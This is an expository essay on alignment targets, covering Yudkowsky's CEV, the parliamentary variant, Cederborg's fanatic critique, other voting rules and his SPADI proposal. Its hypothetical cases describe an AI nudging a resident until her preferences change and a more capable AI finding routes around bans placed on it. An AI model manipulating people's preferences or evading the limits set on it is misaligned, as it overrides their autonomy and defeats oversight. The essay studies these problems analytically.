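# Individual say over how AI systems weight preferences that concern them

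## What it means for an AI to have preferences about a person

People have preferences about each other. For example, a father wants his daughter to study law, and a congregation wants a lapsed member back. An AI system that takes its goals from many people also takes in these preferences, and may come to act on a view of how each person should live, what she should have and what should happen to her. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, argue that each person should have real influence over the view the system adopts about her. Thomas Cederborg has made the most explicit proposal. Voting theory, political philosophy and data-protection law have dealt with closely related problems.

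In a hypothetical town, one AI runs the shared services. It schedules deliveries, books clinic appointments, sends reminders, and tries to run the place as residents would like. One resident, Ruth, sits in her front garden in a dressing gown until noon. She breaks no rule and gets in nobody's way. Three hundred neighbours would mildly prefer that she didn't, and the rest of the town has no opinion. The AI could gently end the habit by scheduling parcels that need a signature at eight, booking her a clinic slot at half past nine, and sending a friendly message about the walking group. After a few months, Ruth might well dress at eight because she likes to. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) explains that behaviour shapes preferences as well as following from them, so a system that changes what people do can also change what they want.

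### The vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y", where A may be an individual or a group. A *preference about a person* is a preference about what someone else is like, has or does, or about what happens to them. Neighbours can hold such a preference, and so can an AI.

A *utility function* represents preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Ruth's function might put her undisturbed mornings 10 points above the nudged ones, while each neighbour's might put the nudged ones 0.1 points higher. Much AI research assumes that human preferences fit this format. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, partly because people may have no common measure for some of the things they care about.

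An *aggregation rule* turns the preferences of many people into one ranking or choice. *Social choice theory* (List, 2013) describes the study of such rules as a cluster of models and results about combining individual inputs into collective outputs. If the town's AI adds up utilities, the neighbours have 300 × 0.1 = 30 points against Ruth's 10, and the nudge goes ahead. If it gives each person one vote, she loses by 300 to 1. Adding also requires a decision about how many of Ruth's points equal one of a neighbour's, because the individual functions don't determine this. One way of deciding this is to rescale everyone's function to the same variance. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that this would let one person who cares about exactly one outcome outvote billions of ordinary people.

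Developers of language models already use an aggregation rule, whether or not they think of it as one. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model, a scoring function that predicts those picks, and use it to steer further training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what this amounts to when annotators disagree. In an idealised setting, with the true share of annotators on each side known for every pair and a free choice of score for every answer, the standard method ranks answers exactly by their Borda score:

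$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y \succ y')\right]$$

Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, and the average runs over randomly drawn alternatives. The rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. The random draw of annotators is a problem for Ruth. If she were one of 301 people judging how an AI should treat her mornings, the formula would give her judgment the same weight as anyone else's, even though the mornings are hers.

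Averaging preferences can hide minority views even on questions that aren't about any particular person. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes current training for this, citing people who dislike AI systems that imitate humans or seek a relationship with the user. Several research groups now want to collect feedback person by person or group by group, which would at least preserve those views. But someone still has to decide how to combine the feedback, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out.

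An *alignment target* is the goal that designers try to give a powerful AI, as distinct from the method they use to instil it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists possible targets for an AI that serves one person: her instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests, or what morality requires. In Ruth's case, these targets can lead to different actions. An AI that follows her instructions would leave her alone if she asked, while one that serves her interests might decide that the walking group would do her good and carry on with the parcels.

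*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes two main kinds of proposal for an AI that serves many people. One relies on aggregation rules. The other rests on the hope that people's views would converge under ideal conditions. It calls for *extrapolation*, which means replacing the preferences people have with those they would have if they knew more and had reflected further. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) would do this for all of humanity. Vallinder's *Preferences*, a dissertation outline written with superintelligent machines in mind, sets out three steps: determine what people prefer, extrapolate those preferences, and then use aggregation to handle any remaining disagreement.

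Extrapolation may not help Ruth. Her neighbours might stop minding once they thought about it, but Gabriel notes, following Hume, that people can be fully informed and reason soundly and still have any goal, including harming others. Extrapolation can also override what Ruth herself says, if the AI concludes that a better-informed Ruth would be up and dressed. Franklin and colleagues add that the usual ideal conditions (calm, time, full information) are themselves preferences about preferences, and that some people feel their true wishes emerge in their more emotional moments. Whoever chooses the conditions therefore partly decides what a person is taken to want.

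A *delegate* is an agent, usually an AI, that bargains or votes for one person. If Ruth had one, it might agree that she would dress by ten on market days in exchange for being left in peace the rest of the week. How well it did would depend heavily on the voting rule and on what the other delegates could threaten.

### Knowing, doing and wanting

Ruth might want a say over what the AI knows about her, what it does to her, or what it wants for her. For example, she could keep the street camera's footage from it, forbid it to reschedule her parcels, or influence whether it ranks "Ruth dressed by eight" above "Ruth in her dressing gown" at all. Here, "wants" means only that the AI ranks outcomes and picks actions that it expects to lead to the higher-ranked ones, whether or not it feels anything.

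The subject here is influence over what the AI wants, because bans on what it does become less effective as it becomes more capable. Suppose Ruth wins her ban on rescheduled parcels, but the AI's ranking stays the same. A weak system gets no further. A more capable one moves the clinic slot instead, and an even more capable one works out that Ruth's sister would happily telephone every morning if somebody suggested it. A ban has to describe the forbidden methods in advance, and a more capable system finds more methods. Gabriel adopts a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a smarter AI's wants have more effect on what happens, more or less by definition. Cederborg similarly argues that a clever AI would be good at getting around constraints, so an ordinary person should care most about which preferences concerning her it ends up with.

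This argument assumes that constraints don't fully hold. Anyone who thinks engineers can write constraints that do could reasonably put control over actions first. A respectable tradition supports that view, treating rights as claims that resist aggregation and mark out things nobody may do to a person. Gabriel takes the tradition seriously but thinks it may be hard to guarantee that a system that learns by optimisation will respect such rights. The most promising method he found in 2020 required designers to specify the constraints fully beforehand, and even then the system respected them only approximately. The two kinds of control also cover different dangers, since an AI with no preferences about Ruth could still flood her garden while repairing the drains.

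### How strong a say

People who agree that Ruth should have "a say" may mean very different things. The possibilities run roughly from weak to strong:

1. *Being heard.* The AI takes in Ruth's objection before it settles its goals, and no rule obliges it to give the objection any particular effect.
2. *A weighted vote.* Her preference enters the aggregation with some weight, perhaps the same as everyone else's. With equal weights she loses, 30 points to 10.
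3. *Extra weight on matters about herself.* Her preference counts for more when the question is her own mornings. Any multiplier above 3 saves her from three hundred neighbours.
4. *A veto.* She can stop the AI from adopting a preference about her, however many people hold it.
5. *Sole control.* She alone settles which preferences about her the AI adopts, including ones that nobody else would have proposed.

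Having a vote means little if you don't know how much weight it carries. Cederborg imagines a family of designs in which every person has a clever delegate, and each delegate holds between zero and 10^20 votes. All of these designs represent everybody, but for any normal person, many of them are close to the worst possible.

The weakness of extra weight is that the multiplier Ruth needs grows with the number of people who disagree with her. Against three thousand neighbours with the same faint dislike, she needs a multiplier of more than 30, and against eight billion people, more than 80 million. A veto works against a crowd of any size, but she gains nothing if the AI falls back on a plan for her that she likes even less. She also can't use a veto to make the AI want something on her behalf, such as a sunnier garden. For that she would need sole control.

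It also matters who holds the power and what it covers. Cederborg discusses a "last judge", a single person whose extrapolated self could veto the AI's whole goal before the AI acts on it. This gives Ruth no say unless she is the judge.

### Goals of its own, or instructions

The town's AI has so far pursued goals of its own. It absorbed the residents' preferences and now acts on them without waiting to be asked. Gabriel contrasts two pictures of successful alignment. In one, the system is a tool that a human principal continuously directs. In the other, the system is unlikely to get that direction, so it needs a more robust capacity for moral decisions.

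If the town had bought the tool, the preference about Ruth might belong to the mayor who types "get her to dress earlier", not to the machine. Ruth's protection would then depend on who may give the system instructions and which ones it refuses. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) insists that an assistant should refuse when a user tries to turn it against other people, whether or not those people use it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and would stop aligning AI to preferences. They want many AI systems, each aligned with norms for its role, such as being a good assistant. Everyone with a stake would negotiate those norms. Ruth would be one of the people negotiating what town assistants may do to residents, which is a more general kind of say than a veto over her own case.

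People disagree about which kind of system deserves attention. In the discussion under Cederborg's post, one commenter argues that instruction-following AI is easier to build and more likely to come first, and that its builders would rather it serve their goals than everyone's. Cederborg replies that this doesn't rule out the other kind later, because the standard plan for reaching CEV itself starts with a limited AI, and whoever controls an obedient system still has to decide what to build with it. The reply seems right, but it shows only that such a system might eventually be built, not how likely that is.

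CEV, Cederborg's own proposal and most of the work on drawing boundaries around a person concern AI that pursues its own goals. The theorems about individual rights, and the proposals to discount what other people want for someone, were made for societies but also apply to any AI that aggregates preferences. Data-protection law, public consultations by AI companies and personal settings deal with systems that work under somebody's direction. Experiments with AI agents that bargain for people, and with AI systems that persuade them, mostly deal with such systems too.

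### Four questions

Any arrangement that promises Ruth a say raises four questions, and a good answer to one can go with a poor answer to another.

A person's say over an AI's preferences about her depends on what she can control and how strong her right is. A right to see her file gives her access to what the AI knows about her, but no control over its goals. The strength of the right matters because a company can call both a suggestion box and a veto "user control".

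If everyone can veto matters about themselves, their vetoes can conflict. Ruth says her dressing gown is her business, but the man across the road sees it from his kitchen every morning and says that what he sees there is his. Someone has to decide where one person's matter ends and the other's begins, or the AI has no permissible option.

To enforce a person's say over how an AI weights preferences about them, a court can fine a company, and a company can change a setting back. If neither can control the AI, the only enforcement may be whatever its designers built into its goal before they switched it on.

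A more capable AI might get around the right by finding a route it doesn't cover, or by changing what Ruth wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems that obtain compliance by shaping what people come to want. If Ruth had a veto, the AI could spend the spring on parcels and walking groups before asking for her consent in June, when she would say yes and mean it. Her veto would not have protected what Franklin and colleagues call *preference-change preferences*, a person's preferences about how her preferences are allowed to form.

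## Parliamentary CEV: an AI guided by everyone, with no individual say

Under Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), everyone alive would help set the goal of a very powerful AI. Ruth would count as one person among billions, even in decisions about her own mornings. In a later version, each person has a delegate in a kind of parliament, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Yudkowsky hoped this would protect minorities who care strongly about something, but it would also give bargaining power to people who want others to suffer.

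### What CEV asks for

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. CEV applies the same idea to humankind, so the AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further in each other's company.

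To find this out, the AI would model each person's mind and predict how these changes would affect it. It would also track what Yudkowsky calls *spread* (how unpredictable the result is), *muddle* (how far the person contradicts herself) and *distance* (how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now).

He thinks a human friend shouldn't extrapolate Ruth's wishes beyond the point where she would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If she has heard the argument and still disagrees, her decision should stand. But he thinks a very powerful AI needs different precautions, and CEV allows it to act on wishes that a person would accept only after long education and argument.

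The AI then looks for *coherence*, which is strong agreement among many extrapolated people without strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer people into a particular future. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* (Yudkowsky, 2016) contrasts pizza toppings with being turned into paperclips. Nearly everyone would object to becoming paperclips, so the AI prevents that, but it leaves the choice of toppings alone.

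Under these rules Ruth would probably be fine, since three hundred faint preferences about a dressing gown are much like a disagreement about toppings. But nothing guarantees that the rules would last. While writing the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky stopped seeing them as fixed parts of the *initial dynamic*, the procedure that runs first and can then rewrite itself, and came to see them as features of a pleasant world that humanity might choose. He worried that if every change required a compromise, people could never replace a poor first draft. So Ruth could soon lose a protection she had at the start, if enough extrapolated people agreed.

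Yudkowsky also describes how badly this could go. If only 20% of people turn out to care about others once the AI has extrapolated them, the remaining 80% might vote to let anyone create conscious beings on their own computers and torture them. They might also vote to drop the 20% from the procedure. He calls this a real possibility and declines to rule it out in advance.

### Why CEV contains no individual rights

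Yudkowsky objects to the alternative of giving each person her own wish, at least about herself, because that choice could not be undone. A collective procedure can decide to become an individual one, but an individual procedure gives people no way to jointly redesign how their wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made about that would be permanent. The programmers would also have to decide what counts as an individual. A six-month-old baby's psychology may contain no wish to grow into an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's volition might turn it into something other than an adult.

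In the reader questions at the end of the essay, one reader worries that a majority could override an inalienable right. Yudkowsky asks whether he would want a small minority's idea of such a right to have power over people who don't share it. The reader replies that the minority should have that power only over themselves. Yudkowsky answers that this would be an individual dynamic, which he has already rejected. He guesses that whatever replaces CEV would include a bill of rights, but he won't write one himself because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

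The hatch argument has some force, since nobody should want a hasty definition of a person's affairs to bind the universe forever. But individuals would gain control only if the collective approved. If the extrapolated majority likes having a say over Ruth, it has little reason to give it up. The 20% in Yudkowsky's example would have no second round in which to object. The only check he allows is an off switch, perhaps held by a last judge.

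### A parliament for one person's doubts

The 2004 essay didn't specify how to weigh a strong minority against a weak majority. The later CEV page borrows a method from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He designed it in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is correct. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. If she gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, she might live selfishly but donate part of her income to reducing existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede everything else in exchange for that.

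With ordinary voting, the 90% bloc would have no reason to trade. To fix this, Bostrom would have the delegates act as if the decision were random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know this. The imagined lottery gives the majority a reason to bargain, without the risk that an option with few votes wins by chance.

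Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare. Thirty also care about vertebrates such as pigs, ten care about all animals including clams, and twenty forbid pork outright. Few delegates rank the curry first, but none strongly objects to it. Each group fears that the draw might pick the option it hates, so each has a reason to offer the others something in exchange for dropping that option. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on curry.

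They argue that this method resists both the tyranny of the majority and *fanaticism*, where an improbable theory takes over because it assigns enormous stakes to its concerns. A theory doesn't get more delegates for assigning higher stakes, but this leaves open how much the other delegates would give up to stop it from getting its way.

Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a family of possible solutions, since voting methods and bargaining rules can vary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) analyze the idea using bargaining theory in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In bargaining theory, much depends on the *baseline*, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. The baseline in Bostrom's parliament is a lottery in which one randomly drawn ballot decides everything. Voting theorists call a similar procedure *random dictator*. Newberry and Ord dislike that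 name for their own method because the delegates bargain first and the ballot may be for a compromise, but the name does fit if no compromise emerges.

### From theories to people

*Parliamentary CEV* gives each living person a delegate to represent their extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky illustrates the appeal with vegans. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world run by a friendly superintelligence, so a small group that cared a great deal could use its influence on that one issue and win. Ruth's delegate could do the same, perhaps giving up her say over street lighting and the bus timetable in return for more say over her mornings.

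But people, unlike moral theories, have preferences about each other, and some of those preferences are hostile. Kira's delegates disagree about pigs and clams, but none of them wants the other delegates to suffer. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows how the parliament handles hostile preferences.

Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents its person perfectly, so the outcome can't be blamed on errors in extrapolation. He also supposes that a tiny number of fanatics believe everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise. They aren't bluffing to gain an advantage, but they would give up a small chance of that punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. All the delegates vote once, on what kind of successor AI to build. Cederborg uses a single vote because separate votes can produce a cycle, in which the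 parliament prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The heretics' delegates act as if even a few votes for the maximum punishment might decide the outcome. They can get rid of those votes only by agreeing to vote for a lesser punishment. Since they prefer the near-certainty of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum one, they agree. The parliament then adopts the lesser punishment with the support of most of the people who will undergo it.

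### What Bill can get

The mechanism is easier to see with ten people. Nine of them favour the same outcome, which is worth 10 to each. The tenth, Bill, would vote for an outcome that costs each of the nine *h*. Let *p* be the chance that the draw picks Bill's vote. If there is no deal, each of the nine expects

$$(1-p)\times 10 - p\times h = 10 - p(10+h)$$

So each of them will give up as much as *p*(10 + *h*) to avert Bill's outcome. With one vote in ten, *p* is 0.1:

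| Cost of Bill's outcome to each of the nine (*h*) | What each expects without a deal | The most each would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | −1 | 11 |
| 1,000 | −91 | 101 |

In the last row, the nine would each accept a guaranteed outcome of −91, even though they outnumber Bill and could each have had 10.

These figures are the most the nine could be pushed to accept losing, and they might end up losing less. The minimum depends on Bill. If he would settle for any outcome in which each of them loses at least 30, then any loss between 30 and 101 is acceptable to both sides, and the result depends on bargaining skill or on rules that nobody has specified. The nine might threaten Bill in return, if the rules let delegates threaten outcomes that their own people don't want. If Bill's satisfaction rises in exact proportion to their losses, he won't accept less than 101, and the range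 shrinks to that single point, the worst for the nine.

Bill's power comes from how severe the harm he wants is. Suppose the tenth person were instead Carol, who wants a statue in the square that would lower everyone else's outcome from 10 to 9. She has one vote, like Bill, but the other nine would each give up at most 0.1 to avoid the statue. With *h* at 1,000, Bill can demand about a thousand times as much as Carol.

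The nine also make concessions to avoid an outcome that can't happen, because the option with the most votes always wins. If Bill refused every deal, he would lose nine to one and nobody would be harmed. The harm occurs because Bill is willing to compromise and the other delegates believe in a lottery that never takes place. Telling them the truth would prevent the harm, but it would also remove the majority's reason to bargain with anyone, including Ruth.

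How much this matters in a world of eight billion people depends on how bad an outcome can be. A single Bill would have about one chance in eight billion, so *h* would have to reach roughly 80 billion before the others would give up the full 10. Cederborg thinks that a sufficiently clever AI could always come up with something far worse than any given punishment. If so, the harm could be large enough to offset Bill's small chance, whatever the size of the population. But if there is some limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person, say −1,000 on this scale, a lone Bill gets almost nothing, and people like him would get more only if they made up a noticeable share of humanity. Defenders of the parliament could reasonably argue for such a limit, though it would protect people only if Bills are also rare.

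The problem can arise without cosmic punishments. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested a version with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking.

### Yudkowsky's acknowledgement

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to his CEV page agreeing with Cederborg. He attributes the problem to *negative skew*, meaning that a hostile person can do 100 units of harm with resources that would let a friendly person do at most 1 unit of good. He supposes that 1% of people would sincerely like to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Those people could then "steal the entire future". The formula above gives the same result, since the others would give up as much as 0.01 × (1 + 100) = 1.01 to avoid the lottery, which is slightly more than the value of Heaven to them.

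He concludes that nobody should start the negotiation from a random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot this sort of problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He suspects that humans at their present level of intelligence shouldn't have been trying to implement it anyway.

This is a generous concession, but it addresses only part of Cederborg's complaint. Yudkowsky blames the baseline, while Cederborg objects to how the AI adopts preferences about a person, because billions of other people dominate that decision and she has no meaningful influence over it. He thinks the same is true of any AI that does what a group wants, whatever its voting rule. His proposed fix, a modified parliament, restricts which preferences about a person the AI may take into account. If Yudkowsky's diagnosis were complete, a different rule or baseline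 should be enough to protect Ruth without any special provision for her.

### Other voting rules

Dropping the imagined lottery takes away Bill's power, but Cederborg points out that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do anything it liked to everyone else. For example, a *Condorcet rule* chooses the option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. If 51% of people share a favourite, that option wins even if it gives them a trivial pleasure and ruins the lives of the other 49%, because the rule doesn't factor in how strong people's preferences are. The minority can't bargain for a better outcome either, since the majority doesn't need its votes.

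One Bill among the ten people would now be harmless, but six Bills could do whatever they wanted. Ruth would still lose to her neighbours. If no majority is united, the rule may give no answer. Newberry and Ord describe three equal groups whose rankings produce a majority for A over B, another for B over C, and a third for C over A.

Adding up people's utilities at least takes strength of feeling into account, and the designers could first rescale each person's utilities to have the same variance across the available options. Newberry and Ord report that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in 2020 work on moral uncertainty, found this method, *variance normalisation*, the most promising way to give moral theories equal influence.

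Suppose there are *n* options. One man values exactly one of them, giving it 1 and all the rest 0. The variance of his utilities is (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*). Rescaling them to a variance of 1 means dividing by the square root of that number, so the gap between his favourite and everything else becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}\approx\sqrt{n}$$

An easier-going person likes half the options equally and dislikes the other half equally. Her variance is 1/4, so her gap is 2 however many options there are. With a million options, the man's gap is about 1,000, so he outvotes nearly 500 people like her, even if they all agree on an alternative.

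There can be far more than a million options, since 68 independent yes-or-no decisions can combine in about 3 × 10^20 ways. If each combination is an option, and the man cares only about getting one particular combination, his gap is about 17 billion. Eight billion people with a gap of 2 each come to 16 billion, so he outweighs them all combined. He needn't wish anyone harm, because he might simply want a particular combination in which Ruth happens to be dressed by eight.

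This also gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the list. Splitting one option into a thousand nearly identical ones changes how much each person's preferences count, even though nobody's wishes have changed. Newberry and Ord note that normalisation can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a standard principle of decision theory that adding or removing an unrelated option shouldn't affect the choice between two others.

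A simpler scale sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. This limits the gap between any two options to 1, but the terrible things a powerful AI could do stretch the bottom of the scale, so even large harms can score close to 1. Suppose the worst it could do to each of the nine is −1,000,000 and the best is still 10. A plan that leaves each of them at −1,000 then scores about 0.999. They each lose roughly 0.001, or 0.009 in total. If Bill rates their favourite outcome at 0 and this plan at 0.01, the plan wins. The imagined lottery had a similar effect. According to Cederborg, the heretics count under its rules as practically indifferent between the lesser punishment and what they really want, because something so much worse is available.

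### Only changes that leave nobody worse off

A more cautious design would let the AI make only *Pareto improvements*, changes that make someone better off and no one worse off. Everyone would in effect have a veto over everything the AI did. Ruth would be protected from the parcels and the walking group, because being nudged out of her dressing gown would make her worse off in her own view. Her veto would also extend beyond preferences about herself, since she could use it to stop a new bus route on the other side of the world.

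Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that among billions of people no action would qualify. The same problem can arise with only two people. If Bill counts every gain to Ruth as a loss to himself, nothing can make her better off without making him worse off. People can also object without malice. One person may sincerely believe that curing a disease defies God's will, while another regards leaving it uncured as an outrage. It is hard to think of a worthwhile action that none of eight billion people would mind. An AI bound by this rule would probably do nothing, which would protect Ruth from that AI but leave her exposed to other dangers, including other people's AIs.

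The claim depends on the baseline against which "worse off" is measured. Suppose a plan leaves each of the nine at 10 and Bill at −20, because he hates to see them happy. Compared with the world as it stands, where everyone is at 0, Bill is worse off and the plan fails. But if the alternative is a catastrophe that would leave everyone at −100, Bill gains 80 and the plan passes. So even among billions of people, some actions could qualify if everyone, including hateful people, would otherwise face something dreadful.

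But a worse baseline also weakens the protection. Against −100, a plan that left Ruth at −90 would count as an improvement for her. In the parliament's lottery, for example, the row where *h* is 1,000 has the nine expecting −91 each if there is no deal. An agreement that takes 60 from each of them leaves them at −50, and Bill, who would have settled for 30, is pleased as well. Everyone is better off than in the lottery, so the deal is a Pareto improvement even though it leaves nine people badly off. Restricting the AI to Pareto improvements can't fix a bad baseline, and the designers have to choose the baseline before anyone gets a veto.

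Giving everyone a veto also encourages *holdouts*, people who refuse a plan they like in order to be paid for agreeing. Suppose a plan would give each of ten people $10, and one of them threatens to block it unless each of the others pays him $9. The others would still gain $1 each, so they might pay, and he would end up with $91. But if two people make this demand, the other eight would each have to pay $18 to gain $10, and the plan would fail. With eight billion vetoes, a great many people would have a reason to try this.

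An AI that could read people's preferences directly might avoid this by checking whether each person would be better off and ignoring anyone who was bluffing. But it would still find the sincere objectors, who were the reason no action qualified in the first place.

### Whether extrapolation would dissolve hatred

A defender of CEV can reply that Bill's wish to hurt people would never reach the parliament. The delegates represent people's extrapolated wishes, and Bill might well stop wanting to hurt anyone if he knew more and had thought about it longer. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is dangerous and has to be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. When the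 AI extrapolates that hope, it predicts a Fred who is horrified at his former self. Yudkowsky therefore wouldn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

He also argues, more broadly, that people who think humanity is rotten must be comparing it with something better, and that their idea of something better came from a human mind. Extrapolation is supposed to draw on the part of a person that makes this judgment. It would also take account of how people improve one another as they grow up together.

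The trouble with the example is that Fred, unlike Cederborg's fanatics, already disapproves of his hatred. The fanatics regard it as a moral truth that heretics deserve to suffer. If a fanatic wishes to be better, he may wish to be more faithful to that belief. More information needn't change his mind, for the reason Gabriel takes from Hume. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but he calls his own reasoning on this worthless because it rests on intuition alone.

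The parliament also needs extrapolation to work much more reliably than the original CEV did. It may be enough for most people to turn out decent when coherence depends on broad agreement, but a few exceptions can do serious harm when the delegates bargain with a lottery as the fallback. Suppose 1% of people are hateful now and extrapolation cures all but one in a thousand of them. One person in 100,000 would still be a Bill. If the outcome he wants would leave everyone else worse off by a million units each, they will each give up about 10 units to avoid the risk of it, which is everything they hoped to gain.

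Designers could remove hostile preferences or hostile people before the bargaining starts. Yudkowsky describes a form of the second option in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The AI first works out everyone's CEV. It then works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project and lets that group approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI starts again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that, given unchecked power, would act with no concern for others. If the contributors reject the new result too, the AI shuts down.

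That filter would exclude Bill. But the AI applies it only if the contributors find the first result too horrible to allow, and Ruth has no part in that decision unless she helped to build the AI. The filter would keep her neighbours, who aren't selfish and care about her welfare. Some of them sincerely believe that she would be happier if she got dressed and joined the walking group, and further reflection might make them more certain.

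## The proposal to give each person influence over an AI's preferences about her

Cederborg proposes to fix the parliament by giving each person influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts, and by writing that influence into the AI's goal from the start. The small literature on this idea consists mostly of his forum posts and the comments beneath them, and none of it sets out a complete design. In the discussion under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he says that nobody works full time on analysing goals of this kind.

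### A filter on the parliament

In August 2023, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposed one change to parliamentary CEV. The delegates still bargain and vote, but the AI ignores some of what people want. A preference about a person, whom he calls Steve, counts only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- it is a form of concern for Steve's well-being
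- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule protects everyone from whom the AI takes its goal, not only Steve. Cederborg uses it to point to a large family of designs. He wanted to show that the fanatics' power comes from the parliament's rules, not from the existence of fanatics. If every possible design failed in the same way, the failure would be no argument against the parliament.

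In the ten-person example, each of the nine would give up as much as 101 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of Bill's worst outcome. Under the modified rule, the AI drops Bill's wish to see them suffer before the bargaining begins, because the wish isn't concern for their well-being and none of them would approve of it. His delegate represents whatever else he wants. Suppose that is a nightly firework display, which would make the others lose some sleep and leave them at 9 instead of 10. Each would now give up at most 0.1 × (10 − 9) = 0.1. Bill keeps his vote and can still trade it, as Carol could with her statue. The delegates still believe in the lottery, but a win for Bill would no longer be terrible for the others.

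The filter covers what people want for each other, so it may miss harm that nobody intends. Suppose Bill bears no grudges but wants a monument made from every brick in town, which would leave the other nine at −50. Each of them would give up as much as 0.1 × (10 + 50) = 6 to prevent it. That is far less than 101, but more than half of what they hoped for. Whether the rule would help them depends on whether Bill's plan counts as a preference about the people who live in the brick buildings. Still, the worst outcomes in Cederborg's argument require someone who wants them, and Bill has no reason to prolong anyone's misery if he only wants the bricks.

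The rule protects Ruth less. It excludes the preferences of neighbours who simply find her dressing gown unsightly, but those who think the walking group would do her good meet the first condition and don't need her approval. If the town's AI adds up utilities, each of these well-meaning neighbours has 0.1 points at stake and Ruth has 10, so her parcels will start arriving at eight if more than a hundred of the three hundred neighbours hold this view.

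The modified parliament gives people a veto over hostile or merely fussy preferences about them, but only an ordinary vote on kind ones. Cederborg gives no reason for exempting kind preferences from the veto. The exemption does help people who can't give approval, such as infants, because without it the AI might have to ignore everyone's good wishes for them.

The word "would" in the second condition is also ambiguous. The rule doesn't specify whether the AI should consult Ruth as she is now, Ruth after a spring of nudges, or an extrapolated version of her.

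### From the filter to SPADI

In January 2025 Cederborg named the general idea *Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence*, or SPADI. An alignment target has this feature if each person has meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. The modified parliament is one attempt to provide SPADI, but a design could provide it without a parliament or an exemption for kindness.

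Cederborg argues that SPADI is necessary for safety, though far from sufficient. His argument takes Steve's point of view, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone builds a powerful AI that takes its goal from billions of people, and it works as intended.
2. The AI is good at bringing about what it wants, including what it wants for Steve.
3. The preferences about Steve that it adopts therefore largely settle what happens to him.
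4. If Steve has no meaningful influence over which ones it adopts, he has no reason to expect it to want to help him rather than hurt him.
5. Launching such an AI is therefore a very bad bet for Steve. Since other designs would give him influence, he should oppose it.

Cederborg doesn't claim that such an AI would be objectively bad. Someone who hates all of humanity might like it, and someone who wants any powerful AI as soon as possible wouldn't care, so he addresses his argument to everyone else.

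Most people who worry about powerful AI will grant that it would get what it wants, unless they trust engineers to write limits that hold. The argument depends much more on the claim that a person without influence has no reason to expect goodwill, which is too strong as stated. A newborn has no influence over what her parents want for her, yet there is usually good reason to expect them to want good things. Steve might also have reason to expect goodwill without influence, if he knows that nearly everyone wishes him well and that the AI will follow what nearly everyone wants.

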